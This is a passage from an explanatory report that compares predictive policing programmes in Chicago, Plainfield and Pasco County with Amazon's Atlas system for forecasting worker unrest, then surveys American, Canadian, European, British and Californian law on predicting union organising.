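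Every sworn officer could look up the scores, and many misunderstood them. One district commander estimated that about 95% of the people scored were gang members or associates, but the figure in the department's own data was 16.3%. The county sheriff also had access to the scores, although senior staff told the inspectors that no outside agency did, and the police sometimes passed scores to prosecutors and the mayor's office. People whom officers had warned because of a score could face harsher charges if they were later arrested.

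*Patrolling the Future* (2020), a student's honours thesis, reports that people eligible for the list were 2.07 times as likely as similar people to be found not guilty of all charges, a result driven by those with earlier drug arrests. Police may have been arresting them on weaker evidence. One thesis isn't enough to establish that, but the result is consistent with other signs that a score made officers more suspicious of a person.

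The department dropped the scores in November 2019. By then it had used six versions, and nobody had evaluated the second to the fifth.

### Plainfield, where nobody acted on the forecasts

When police act on a forecast, it becomes harder to check, as it does when an employer acts on one, because officers who visit a street may deter a burglary there. Plainfield, a New Jersey city of about 54,000 people, avoided this problem by accident. Its police paid $20,500 for a year of forecasts from Geolitica, formerly called PredPol, but hardly looked at them. Patrols passed through only 129 of the 23,760 predicted locations at the predicted time, and officials said even those visits were coincidences. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), by The Markup, an American news organisation that investigates technology, could therefore compare the forecasts with what happened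 when police did not act on them.

Each forecast named a type of crime, a box about 500 feet square and a police shift of nearly 12 hours. For The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), journalists removed the 129 visited locations and enlarged the boxes slightly to give the software the benefit of the doubt. They counted a forecast as correct if someone reported that type of crime in that box during that shift. The table compares their results with those for the first Chicago list.

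| Forecast | Number of forecasts | Share that came true | Share of actual events forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago: person will be murdered within a year | 426 | 0.7% | 3 of 405 (0.7%) |
| Plainfield: robbery or aggravated assault | 5,722 | 0.6% | 20 of 139 (14%) |
| Plainfield: burglary | 10,141 | 0.1% | 8 of 116 (7%) |
| Plainfield: all predicted crimes | 23,631 | Under 0.5% | 34 of 336 (10%) |

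The low figures in the third column come mostly from low base rates. Geolitica made about 80 forecasts a day for Plainfield, where residents and police never recorded more than 22 crimes in one day, so most of the forecasts were bound to be wrong. People on the Chicago list were murdered at roughly 233 times the rate of residents without a criminal record, but 423 of the 426 survived the year.

The Plainfield check has limits. Victims report fewer than half of crimes, so some of the boxes counted as wrong may have contained an unreported crime. If the police heard about only half, the true success rate could be twice as high, which would still be under 1%. Plainfield is also small, and Geolitica had warned the police in Elgin, Illinois, that the software might not work well where there was little crime.

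Atlas estimates whether a building of 2,000 people will see a protest in the next few months, which is much easier than Geolitica's task of placing a burglary within 500 feet and 12 hours. The Plainfield figures therefore don't show that Atlas is inaccurate, but they do show that an organisation can pay for forecasts without finding out whether they are any good. Geolitica's website quoted praise from a Plainfield sergeant who described a robbery ten feet from a predicted spot. With 80 boxes a day, a hit like that was bound to happen eventually. An executive who remembers the low-scoring warehouse that went on to hold a walkout could be just as impressed without knowing how often the forecasts are right.

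Elgin's police chief wrote that her officers thought they could make similar forecasts from experience. Site managers may feel the same about Atlas. A warehouse manager who walks past the broken fans every day hardly needs a score to know that workers are angry, but someone at head office might need one.

Forecasting where crime will happen need not lead to more policing. The Markup describes how Newark, also in New Jersey, used a method that matches crimes to land use and found many serious assaults on vacant lots. Community groups turned some of the city-owned lots into well-lit green spaces. The equivalent at work would be using Atlas to find the broken fans and replacing them.

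### Pasco County, where deputies acted on every name

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, began a programme in 2011 that listed people as "prolific offenders" and sent deputies to check on them. A former deputy said the orders were to "make their lives miserable until they move or sue", according to the Institute for Justice (2021), a law firm that sued on behalf of residents. The institute says deputies arrived unannounced, demanded to come in, and wrote tickets for missing house numbers or long grass if the family refused. FOX 13's *Pasco Sheriff's Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program* reported that one plaintiff, Robert Jones, said deputies came to his home hundreds of times in a year and arrested him six times and his teenage son 16 times.

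The office also flagged schoolchildren as "at risk" if they got one D in a semester, were absent three or four times in a quarter, or had been victims of certain crimes, according to Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff's Office Agrees To End 'Predictive Policing' Program That Targeted Students*.

The case ended in December 2024, on the eve of trial. Wilson's *Case Closed* (2024), written for the Institute for Justice, reports that the sheriff promised never to resume the programme and admitted repeatedly violating the First, Fourth and Fourteenth Amendments, which protect freedom of association, the privacy of the home and fair legal process. A sheriffs' insurance fund paid the $105,000 settlement, according to 101.5 Vibe's *Pasco County Sheriff's Office Settles Predictive Policing Case*. Much of the detail comes from the plaintiffs and their lawyers, but the sheriff's office made its admissions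 in a signed agreement, and Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program to Settle Lawsuit* (2024) describes body camera footage of deputies threatening families with citations.

Pasco's programme is the most useful of the three for thinking about named workers. The grass may really have been too long, and a deputy may write a ticket for that, but the abuse was using a list to choose whom to ticket. An employer could do something similar by enforcing break times to the minute for one outspoken packer and ignoring the same lapses by everyone else. Each warning would be accurate, so the packer would have trouble proving why she got them. The Pasco families could prove their case because a deputy talked, cameras were running and a court could order the sheriff's office to hand over evidence.

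The former deputy's phrase also fits an employer's interests rather well. Most families will put up with a lot before they leave the county, because they would give up their home and neighbours, but a warehouse worker who is miserable enough can resign within a week, without the employer having to dismiss her.

### How a forecast can confirm itself

Jones and his son were arrested 22 times between them. If arrests moved a person up the list, as they raised scores in Chicago, then arrests resulting from the visits would have given police a reason for more visits. Researchers call this a feedback loop. People use the forecast to decide where to look, and what they find goes into the next forecast.

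Suppose two neighbourhoods, A and B, have the same amount of crime, and an officer has a 10% chance of finding an offence on each visit to either. By luck, the police log starts with six incidents in A and four in B. The department makes 100 visits a month and divides them in proportion to the log, so A gets 60 and B gets 40. On average, officers find six offences in A and four in B. The log then shows 12 and eight, so the department splits the next month's visits 60 to 40 again and never learns that the two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime.

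In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) prove that if the chance of finding an offence is 10% in area A and 11% in area B, and the police learn only from the offences they find themselves, they will end up sending everyone to B. The right share for B, in proportion to those chances, would be about 52% of visits.

That result describes the very long run. With 100 visits a month and a log that starts with five incidents in each place, B would get only about 61% of the visits after ten years. Larger differences take effect faster. The researchers simulated 1,000 days of drug policing in two parts of Oakland, California, using public health estimates of drug use. The area with more drug use should have had 57% of the police but ended up with all of them.

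Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop, because people phone the police whether or not a patrol has been sent. In the simulation, giving those reports the same weight as officers' own findings reduced the error but didn't remove it. The researchers propose discounting what officers find in places they visit often. If officers go to A on 90% of days, the department discards 90% of the incidents they find there. With this correction, the simulated police divided their patrols in roughly the right proportions. The method assumes that reports and discoveries both reflect the true amount of crime, which the researchers doubt.

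Suppose that two warehouses each have 20 incidents a month that Amazon would count as employee relations events, such as a group taking a demand to a manager. Local managers notice four of the 20. Visiting labour relations staff, who are there to look for such incidents, notice ten. A hot July lowers the first warehouse's score, so head office sends the visitors there. After six months the log shows 60 events at the first warehouse and 24 at the second, so the first looks two and a half times as restless, although both had the same number of incidents. If the log affects the score, the extra recorded events will keep the first warehouse's score low, and head office will keep the visitors there.

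Nobody has shown that this feedback loop has happened at Amazon. Some of the records in Atlas, such as temperature and local wages, don't depend on how many managers are watching, so they would limit the error much as residents' reports do in predictive policing. The size of this effect depends on how much weight they get. The company could measure the loop by sending a few labour relations staff to randomly chosen sites and comparing what they notice there with what they notice at low-scoring sites.

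The loop can also run the other way, with scrutiny reducing what people report. Workers who see strangers from head office on the floor may stop posting on the feedback board, which raises the site's score and makes the visit look like a success. Cities may have the same problem. The Markup cites research that found that calls to New York's 311 line, where residents report potholes and other problems, fell in neighbourhoods where the police used more force. That resembles the system avoidance Brayne found among people with police contact.

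### Whom people are seen with

Amnesty International UK's 2025 report *Automated Racism* found that almost three-quarters of British police forces had used forecasting tools, many more of them for places than for people. Amnesty, which campaigns for a ban on these tools, argued that they reproduce the bias in police records and that people will avoid places and company that may count against them. The claim about avoidance is closer to a reasoned expectation than a measurement, since nobody has counted how many people avoid places or other people because of a forecast.

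The expectation is reasonable, though, when a forecast uses people's associations as evidence. Chicago's first model used only associations. The Pasco settlement also treated the pressure on families as a question of association, because deputies visited parents over what a son might do. Amazon's managers already look for "informal leaders". If they also recorded who ate lunch with whom, a worker could lower her own risk by sitting somewhere else. But she would have to know about the practice first, and most people listed in Chicago and Pasco probably learned of the lists when officers came to their door.

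### What police use now

All three of these American programmes have ended. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which sells a gunshot detection system, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved its customers to Resource Router, a product that also directs patrols. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought the code that predicted crimes. In August 2025, the British government announced that it wanted to have a map by 2030 forecasting where crimes will happen across England and Wales. The European Union has banned some forecasts of whether a person will commit a crime, but forecasts of where crimes will happen are still widely allowed.

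There is some evidence for forecasting where crime will happen. Saunders and colleagues cite two field experiments. In one, co-written by people who developed the software, the software predicted crime better than human analysts did, and crime fell. In the other, police forecast high-risk blocks, but property crime did not fall. Failures are also better known than successes would be, because lawsuits and investigative journalism focus on failures.

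### How far the comparison holds

The biggest difference between predicting shootings and predicting union drives is that a shooting has a victim, so police who correctly predict and prevent one have done some good. An employer that correctly predicts a union drive has only found people using a legal right. Better software would therefore resolve many of the complaints about Chicago's list, but not the objection to forecasting organisers.

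Police also face more scrutiny than private employers. Chicago had an inspector general who could question commanders. The *Chicago Sun-Times* fought a long legal battle for a version of the list, and KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* reports that the newspaper found people on it who had never been charged with a violent crime. In a case led by Southern Legal Counsel, a public interest law firm, a Florida appeal court ruled that the Pasco sheriff had broken public records law by withholding documents. Private employers have no general duty to show their records to a newspaper. Whole Foods' heat map became public through a leak, and Atlas through a labour dispute in Canada.

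Mistakes also cause different harm. Police can arrest people, which is worse than anything an employer can do, but if they arrest the wrong person they must eventually satisfy a prosecutor or a judge. The not guilty verdicts in the Chicago thesis suggest that courts caught some errors, though only after the arrest. An American employer that dismisses someone at will doesn't have to satisfy anyone beforehand, and a worker who wants to challenge the dismissal has to bring a case.

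The policing record supports some of the worry that predicting worker dissent could deter organising. Officers who had a list but no instructions for using it watched the people on it more closely. They passed scores to colleagues who misunderstood them, and kept using old scores for more than two years. None of this required bad intentions, and a company could easily do the same with a score meant for planning staff numbers. The Pasco case shows how far people can go when they are told to put pressure on those listed.

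Predictive policing does not show whether forecasts keep workers out of unions. Chicago's list did not reduce shootings, but Atlas could still reduce organising, because a warehouse manager decides which shift an organiser works and who works beside her. A police commander had very little control over whom a listed man met in the evening or whether he was shot.

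## What does the law say about predicting organising?

Labour law mostly restricts what employers do in response to a forecast, such as moving an organiser to the night shift. It forbids them to threaten, punish or spy on people who organise, however they came to suspect them. A few newer rules restrict the forecast itself, usually by limiting what a company may do with personal data. Atlas is a useful test of these rules because Amazon has scored sites in several legal systems, in Riverside, California; Delta, British Columbia; and Coventry, England.

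### What American employers may watch

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector workers the right to organise, bargain and take other "concerted" action over their pay and conditions. As Frerick and colleagues explain, workers have this right before any union is involved. It covers two warehouse workers comparing their pay, or shop staff discussing a new rota in a group chat. The Act therefore protects the private first weeks of a drive, when an employer can do the most damage. It does not cover supervisors, farm workers, domestic workers or independent contractors.

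An employer breaks the law if it interferes with, restrains or coerces workers who use these rights, and spying can count as interference. The National Labor Relations Board looks for conduct out of the ordinary. It has ruled against managers who watched workers through binoculars, photographed them because of their union activity, posted guards where there had been none, or started sitting with workers at breaks during a campaign. Giving the impression of spying is also illegal, and in one case a video camera pointed at workers had the same chilling effect whether or not it held a tape.

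Managers may, however, notice organising that happens in front of them. A company may also keep using cameras or monitoring software that it installed before the organising began, as long as it doesn't then direct them at organisers. Without this allowance, any shop with a security camera would break the law as soon as two cashiers talked about wages beneath it. Frerick and colleagues object that it encourages employers to monitor early and heavily. Suppose one shop installs 30 cameras to prevent theft before any organising begins, and another installs 30 after hearing about a union. Staff at both shops have to organise under 30 cameras, but only the second shop has broken the law.

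Most of Atlas would probably be treated as ordinary too. It draws on records that Amazon already kept, such as injuries and turnover, and on a feedback board that workers know managers can read. The rule against giving the impression of spying is little help to workers either, because Amazon kept the scores confidential. A manager who told staff at Riverside that head office expected them to organise next would have a much weaker legal defence. So might managers who log card signings for head office, depending on how they found out who had signed.

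### When constant monitoring is the routine

Mignucci thinks the Board is wrong to treat algorithmic monitoring as ordinary. A supervisor who puts cameras in the break room after hearing rumours of a union drive clearly breaks the law, and so does a manager who searches emails for hints of one. In her view, software that tracks every worker all day discourages organising at least as much, but employers who use it escape liability because the Board's test looks for departures from routine, and constant monitoring of everyone is their routine.

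Mignucci wants the Board to find that an employer breaks the law whenever it imposes algorithmic management without negotiating. The Board would then order the employer to bargain with its workers over the technology, even if no union had won a vote. She acknowledges that this would change American labour law a great deal. Her rule would also cover software that sets quotas and has nothing to do with unions. A narrower rule could cover only forecasts of union activity, for which employers have fewer innocent explanations.

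In October 2022 Jennifer Abruzzo, then the Board's general counsel (its chief prosecutor), proposed a less drastic rule. The Board would presume that an employer had broken the law if its monitoring and management practices, taken together, would tend to stop a reasonable worker from organising. The employer could defend the practices as narrowly tailored to a legitimate business need. Even if that need outweighed the workers' rights, the employer would have to tell them what technology it used, why, and what it did with the information.

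Disclosure would have made the most difference to Atlas, because Riverside's workers could have learned about the scoring from Amazon rather than from the press. Mignucci doubts the rest of the proposal would have achieved much. She expects Amazon would meet the business-need test by arguing that its delivery schedules are too tight for human managers to handle all the discipline.

The Board never adopted the proposal, so its older test still applies. President Trump dismissed Abruzzo in January 2025, and the general counsel's office withdrew her memo the following month. That December the Senate confirmed Crystal Carey as general counsel. In a 2018 letter that Mignucci cites, Carey, then a lawyer representing Amazon, told a regional office of the Board that the company's system tracked each worker's productivity and automatically generated warnings and dismissals. The general counsel decides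 which cases to prosecute, and workers cannot sue under the Act themselves, so Abruzzo's theory is unlikely to reach the Board soon.

### Punishing someone for what she might do

A worker who says her employer punished her for organising must normally prove that she took part in protected activity, that the employer knew about it, and that hostility to it was part of the employer's motive. The employer can still win by showing that it would have done the same anyway.

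American law already forbids the clearest kind of anticipatory repression, in which an employer punishes a particular worker because it expects her to organise. In a 2011 case against the research company Parexel, the National Labor Relations Board ruled that an employer breaks the law if it dismisses someone to stop her from starting protected discussions with her colleagues, even if she has not yet had any.

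A worker still has to prove her employer's motive. Suppose Amazon puts a site in Tier 2 in March and moves an outspoken packer to nights in April, along with 30 other people. Her best evidence is the Tier 2 listing, which she doesn't know exists. She has six months to file a charge, but Riverside's score used data from 2024 and became public only in 2026. Frerick and colleagues point out that automated quotas make motive even harder to prove, because nearly everyone misses a quota at some point.

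### What British Columbia's board did about Delta

British Columbia's labour board gave workers at Amazon's Delta warehouse a much stronger remedy than American workers usually get, without any rule on forecasting. In July 2025 it recognised Unifor without a vote after finding that Amazon had gone on an "artificial" hiring spree and sent workers "coercive and intimidating" messages (Mach, 2025, *BC labour board’s certification of Amazon union represents rare move for province*). The board said nothing less would deal with the consequences or deter Amazon.

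Hiring can push a union that already has enough cards below the province's 55% threshold, since 230 cards are 57.5% of 400 workers but only 51% of 450. Amazon argued it had needed the extra staff, and asked the board to reconsider. CFJC Today's *Amazon’s bid to overturn B.C. labour ruling on workers’ unionization rejected* reports that a second panel refused, and described Amazon's conduct as "manipulating the employee list in order to avoid certification".

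Amazon also objects that the board took the decision away from its employees. The objection is serious because recognition without a vote can give people a union that most of them don't want. The board answered that, after Amazon's campaign, a vote would not have shown what the employees wanted.

The forecast had no known part in the ruling, which concerned Amazon's hiring and its messages. Unifor later tried to use the training documents, which include the lists of sites at risk, in new complaints, arguing that they could help show that hostility to unions had motivated Amazon. Amazon called them legally irrelevant. As Sagan reports, the board ruled in May 2026 that the union could not use them because its original complaints had not mentioned training. The board did not decide whether Amazon may forecast union activity. But the ruling is a problem for unions, because it is hard to complain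 about a forecast before seeing the documents that describe it.

The dispute over a first contract also went against Amazon. Unifor's *Labour board slams Amazon and orders first contract arbitration* says that months of mediation failed, and that on 4 August 2026 the board ordered an independent arbitrator to set the terms. Amazon had argued that the "fundamental right to strike" weighed against arbitration. In *The Odyssey*, Doorey found this argument absurd coming from such an anti-union company.

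The arbitrator imposed the contract on 13 November 2026. It covers 800 people and is the first for Amazon workers in North America, according to Unifor's *Amazon workers in Delta win first union contract in North America* (2026). It raises hourly pay to $29 by the end of the agreement, provides up to 18 weeks of severance pay, and gives people with ten years' service an extra week of holiday.

Amazon replied that the terms were largely what workers already had, and that union dues would cost them up to C$1,064 in the first year. Someone working 2,000 hours a year would need a rise of about 53 cents an hour to cover the maximum dues. ABC News' *Amazon vows to fight the company's first North American union contract* (2026) reports that Amazon has asked the province's Supreme Court to overturn the order that led to the contract. If the order stands, the contract runs until November 2029.

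Workers could still lose the contract. Some employees have applied to remove Unifor, and the board has held a vote but sealed the ballot box while it decides whether Amazon's conduct tainted the application. Doorey says that if the board counts the ballots and Unifor has lost, the contract becomes void. Doorey also says Amazon might close the warehouse, though doing so to avoid a contract would be illegal. In January 2025 Amazon announced that it would close all its Quebec operations, including a unionised warehouse in Laval, and the union there alleges that it did so to avoid bargaining.

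### Europe's ban on prediction

The clearest ban on predicting who will organise is in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive. It applies only to businesses that use automated systems to organise individuals' work at a customer's request, such as ride-hailing and food delivery apps. Article 7(1)(d) forbids them to use automated systems to process personal data to predict whether people will exercise fundamental rights, including freedom of association and the right to collective bargaining and action. Other parts of Article 7 forbid them to infer trade union membership, process private conversations, or collect data about people who are neither working nor offering to work. Self-employed couriers and drivers have the same protection as employees.

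Under this rule, which has no equivalent in American labour law, a courier does not need to prove a motive or a punishment. A delivery app that uses couriers' messages to predict who will strike breaks the rule even if it never acts on the prediction.

But the directive would not cover Atlas, which Amazon uses in the United States, Canada and Britain, all outside the EU. Even in an EU country, a warehouse worker on a fixed shift doesn't fit the directive's description of platform work, though a driver who accepts deliveries through an app might. The ban also applies only to personal data, so a platform could still forecast strikes from fuel prices, the local minimum wage and the dates of past strikes.

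Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Workers cannot normally enforce a directive directly against a private company, so a courier in a country that missed the deadline has to wait for its parliament to act.

Employers in the EU must follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives special protection to data about trade union membership, as it does to data about health and religion. An employer may process such data only in limited circumstances, for example to carry out a duty under employment law. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection also covers sensitive facts that someone could deduce from other data. The case concerned a Lithuanian official whose published declaration of interests could reveal his sexual orientation through his partner's name.

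A file like IRI's, which rated hospital workers by their support for a union, would almost certainly need this protection. It is less clear whether a prediction that somebody will join a union next year would need it. A regulator could argue that the prediction reveals the person's sympathies, and the employer could reply that sympathy is not membership. The directive removes this doubt for platforms by banning both inferences and predictions.

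The EU's AI Act adds only limited protection. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and systems that use biometric data, such as a face or voice, to deduce whether someone belongs to a union. The European Commission's guidance limits the emotion ban to biometric data too, so software that judges workers' mood from written posts, as Atlas does, would not be covered. The Act also sets stricter duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that evaluate individual workers' behaviour. Employers will have to tell staff before using one. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

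### Britain's blacklisting rules

Britain has kept most of the GDPR in its own law, so Coventry's workers have similar data rights. It also banned blacklists in 2010, after the raid on the Consulting Association. The regulations cover lists of current or former union members, and of people who have taken part in union activities, if the lists were compiled so that employers could discriminate against them.

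A forecast fits this definition badly because a computer's list of likely organisers would include people who have never joined a union or been to a meeting. The employer could also say that it made the list to plan staffing. The Employment Rights Act 2025 allows ministers to extend the rules to lists made with predictive technology, and the government plans to do so in 2027.

Unless the new regulations go beyond lists, they would not cover an Atlas score, which ranks buildings. They would be more relevant when managers then identify "informal leaders" at a restless site. Amazon could argue that it keeps those names to help managers communicate. The wording will therefore matter, particularly whether a worker must prove why the employer made the list or only how the employer used it.

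### California's new laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed four laws on AI at work on 30 September 2026. One of them, SB 947, stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss anyone, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a human must back up the decision with other relevant information. Workers will also be able to find out that AI played a part in the decision and ask for the data behind it. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) by CDF Labor Law, a firm that represents employers.

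SB 947 would do little about Riverside's score, since Atlas doesn't discipline or dismiss anyone. If a manager read the score and chose whom to move, a human would already have made the decision.

Earlier drafts came much closer to covering forecasting. Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reports that a bill Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have prohibited companies from using automated systems to discipline workers for unionising. The version of SB 947 that the state Senate first approved would have banned systems that use workers' personal information to "predict" what they will do, according to *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. McNerney's announcement of the final bill, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, describes a law about discipline and dismissal, so legislators seem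 to have removed the ban on prediction before passing the bill.

Another of the four laws, AB 1883, may have more bearing on Atlas. Merchant (2026) describes it in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* as a ban on using AI to surveil or predict workers' emotional states. Atlas sorts colleagues' reactions to a post into positive, negative and neutral. How regulators and courts read the law will determine whether that counts as inferring emotions, and whether it matters that Amazon does it for a whole site.

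The Stop Spying Bosses Act, proposed in Congress, would go further than any of these laws by banning employers from using workers' data to monitor their union activity.

### Is a score for a building personal data?

Amazon has replied to critics that Atlas rates buildings rather than people, which is also its best legal defence. In European and British law, personal data is information about a person who can be identified, and nobody can be identified from a score of 223 for a building with 2,000 workers. California's privacy law also excludes aggregate information.

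But to make the score, Amazon needs individual people's posts, their replies to daily questions and their first-aid records, which are health data. At Coventry, it would therefore need a lawful reason to use these records and would have to tell workers why it was using them. Companies generally may not collect personal data for one purpose and then use it for an incompatible one, and a worker who has a cut hand bandaged doesn't expect the record to be used to predict union activity.

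Amazon could argue that it is only producing statistics, which European and British law treat more leniently as long as the company doesn't use the results, or the data behind them, to make decisions about particular people. That argument may succeed if head office uses Coventry's score to decide how many safety inspectors to send, but it fails if a manager uses the score to look into the posts from one loading dock and then picks four people to talk to.

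California's privacy law also requires employers' use of personal data to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purposes they disclose. Frerick and colleagues argue that interfering with a union campaign could never be a legitimate purpose. Employers would probably respond that they were using the data only to measure morale.

### Who could find out about a forecast?

A worker in Britain or California can ask her employer for the data it holds about her, and in California a union can ask on her behalf. A packer at Coventry might receive her posts, her answers to the daily questions and her scanning record. She would not receive the site's score, even if all her colleagues asked too, because it is not about any individual worker.

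Some American states require employers to tell workers about monitoring. New York employers must notify new hires of electronic monitoring and have them acknowledge the notice. A Maine law passed in 2026 requires employers to disclose surveillance before they begin it, and lets workers refuse to install data-collecting apps on their own phones. Workers who are notified that their company monitors email do not learn from that notice that it also forecasts union drives.

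Forecasts by outside consultants are in theory easier to discover, because American disclosure rules cover surveillance. But the rules exempt consultants who only give advice. In 2016 the Department of Labor estimated that closing this gap would increase the number of reports consultants file from 387 to 4,194.

If an employer buys files on its workers from an outside firm, the Fair Credit Reporting Act may also require it to get the workers' permission and to give them a copy of the file before acting against them. In 2024 the federal consumer finance regulator said that the Act could cover algorithmic scores. The Trump administration has since withdrawn that guidance, but plaintiffs are testing the idea in a lawsuit over Eightfold AI's hiring software. The Act would not apply to Atlas, because Amazon built it for itself from its own records and public information.

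In practice, these secrets tend to come out by accident. In 2020 Hamburg's data protection regulator fined the clothing chain H&M €35.3 million for keeping detailed notes on the private lives of staff at its Nuremberg service centre. Staff found out because a technical error made the files visible across the company for a few hours.

### What could workers win?

The remedies vary much more than the rules do. The table leaves out the platform directive, whose penalties depend on national law, and SB 947, which has not yet taken effect.

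| Law | Who brings the case | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| US National Labor Relations Act | The general counsel, after a worker or union files a charge | Reinstatement and back pay, but no fine |
| British Columbia's labour code | Usually the union | Recognition without a vote, back pay, an imposed first contract |
| European and British data protection law | A regulator, or the worker in court | An order to stop using the data, compensation, a fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover or a fixed sum if higher |
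| Britain's 2010 blacklisting rules | The worker | At least £5,000 if a tribunal finds that she lost a job or suffered harm because of a list |
| California's privacy law | State authorities only | Penalties, but workers cannot sue over misuse of their data |

Most of these remedies deal with one worker, but a successful forecast harms everyone who would have joined her. Mignucci therefore favours bargaining orders, which would benefit the whole workforce. One obstacle she identifies is that the Act forbids the Board to reinstate anyone dismissed for cause. An automated record of missed quotas can provide that cause.

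Even British Columbia's remedies were slow, and the contract arrived 33 months after Amazon sent extra managers to Delta. If half of a warehouse's staff leave each year, only about 15% of the original workers would remain after 33 months.

Data protection law carries the largest fines, and in principle a regulator could order a company to delete a forecast it had made unlawfully. But fines go to the state, not to the workers, and deleting the forecast would not restart an organising drive.

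### What employers object to

Employers argue that they need to know about trouble in advance, because a walkout can leave food to spoil or patients without care, and a company has to protect its premises. This argument is weaker where unions must give notice. British unions must give an employer at least ten days' notice of a strike, and American unions must give hospitals the same, so those employers can prepare without a forecast. The argument is stronger at an American warehouse without a union, where workers can walk out with no notice, as they did at Riverside. Even there, an employer can plan deliveries by estimating the likelihood of a stoppage from past walkouts, without knowing what anyone wrote on a feedback board.

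A second complaint is that rules on workplace software are so broad that they hamper ordinary management. Newsom partly agreed when he vetoed the 2025 bill. According to the employers' law firm Fisher Phillips, he objected that companies would have had to notify workers about even "the most innocuous tools", such as basic scheduling software. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 over compliance costs and potential penalties. Workers would soon stop reading notices about every program, which is a reason to restrict particular uses, such as predicting who will organise, rather than every tool that could serve them. A ban on one use is easy to follow for a company that does not want to predict organising, but regulators would find it harder to check than a rule about notices.

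The free speech argument against banning forecasts is the hardest to answer. American law protects an employer's right to express its views on unions if it doesn't threaten workers or promise them benefits, and Amazon says that talking openly about unions is legal. Forecasts help the company choose where to talk. Unions and political parties also choose where to campaign, so an employer could reasonably ask why it alone should have to do so without forecasts. However, a ban would not limit what Amazon could say. It could still give the same talk at every warehouse, but it couldn't use workers' own complaints to decide where to give it first.
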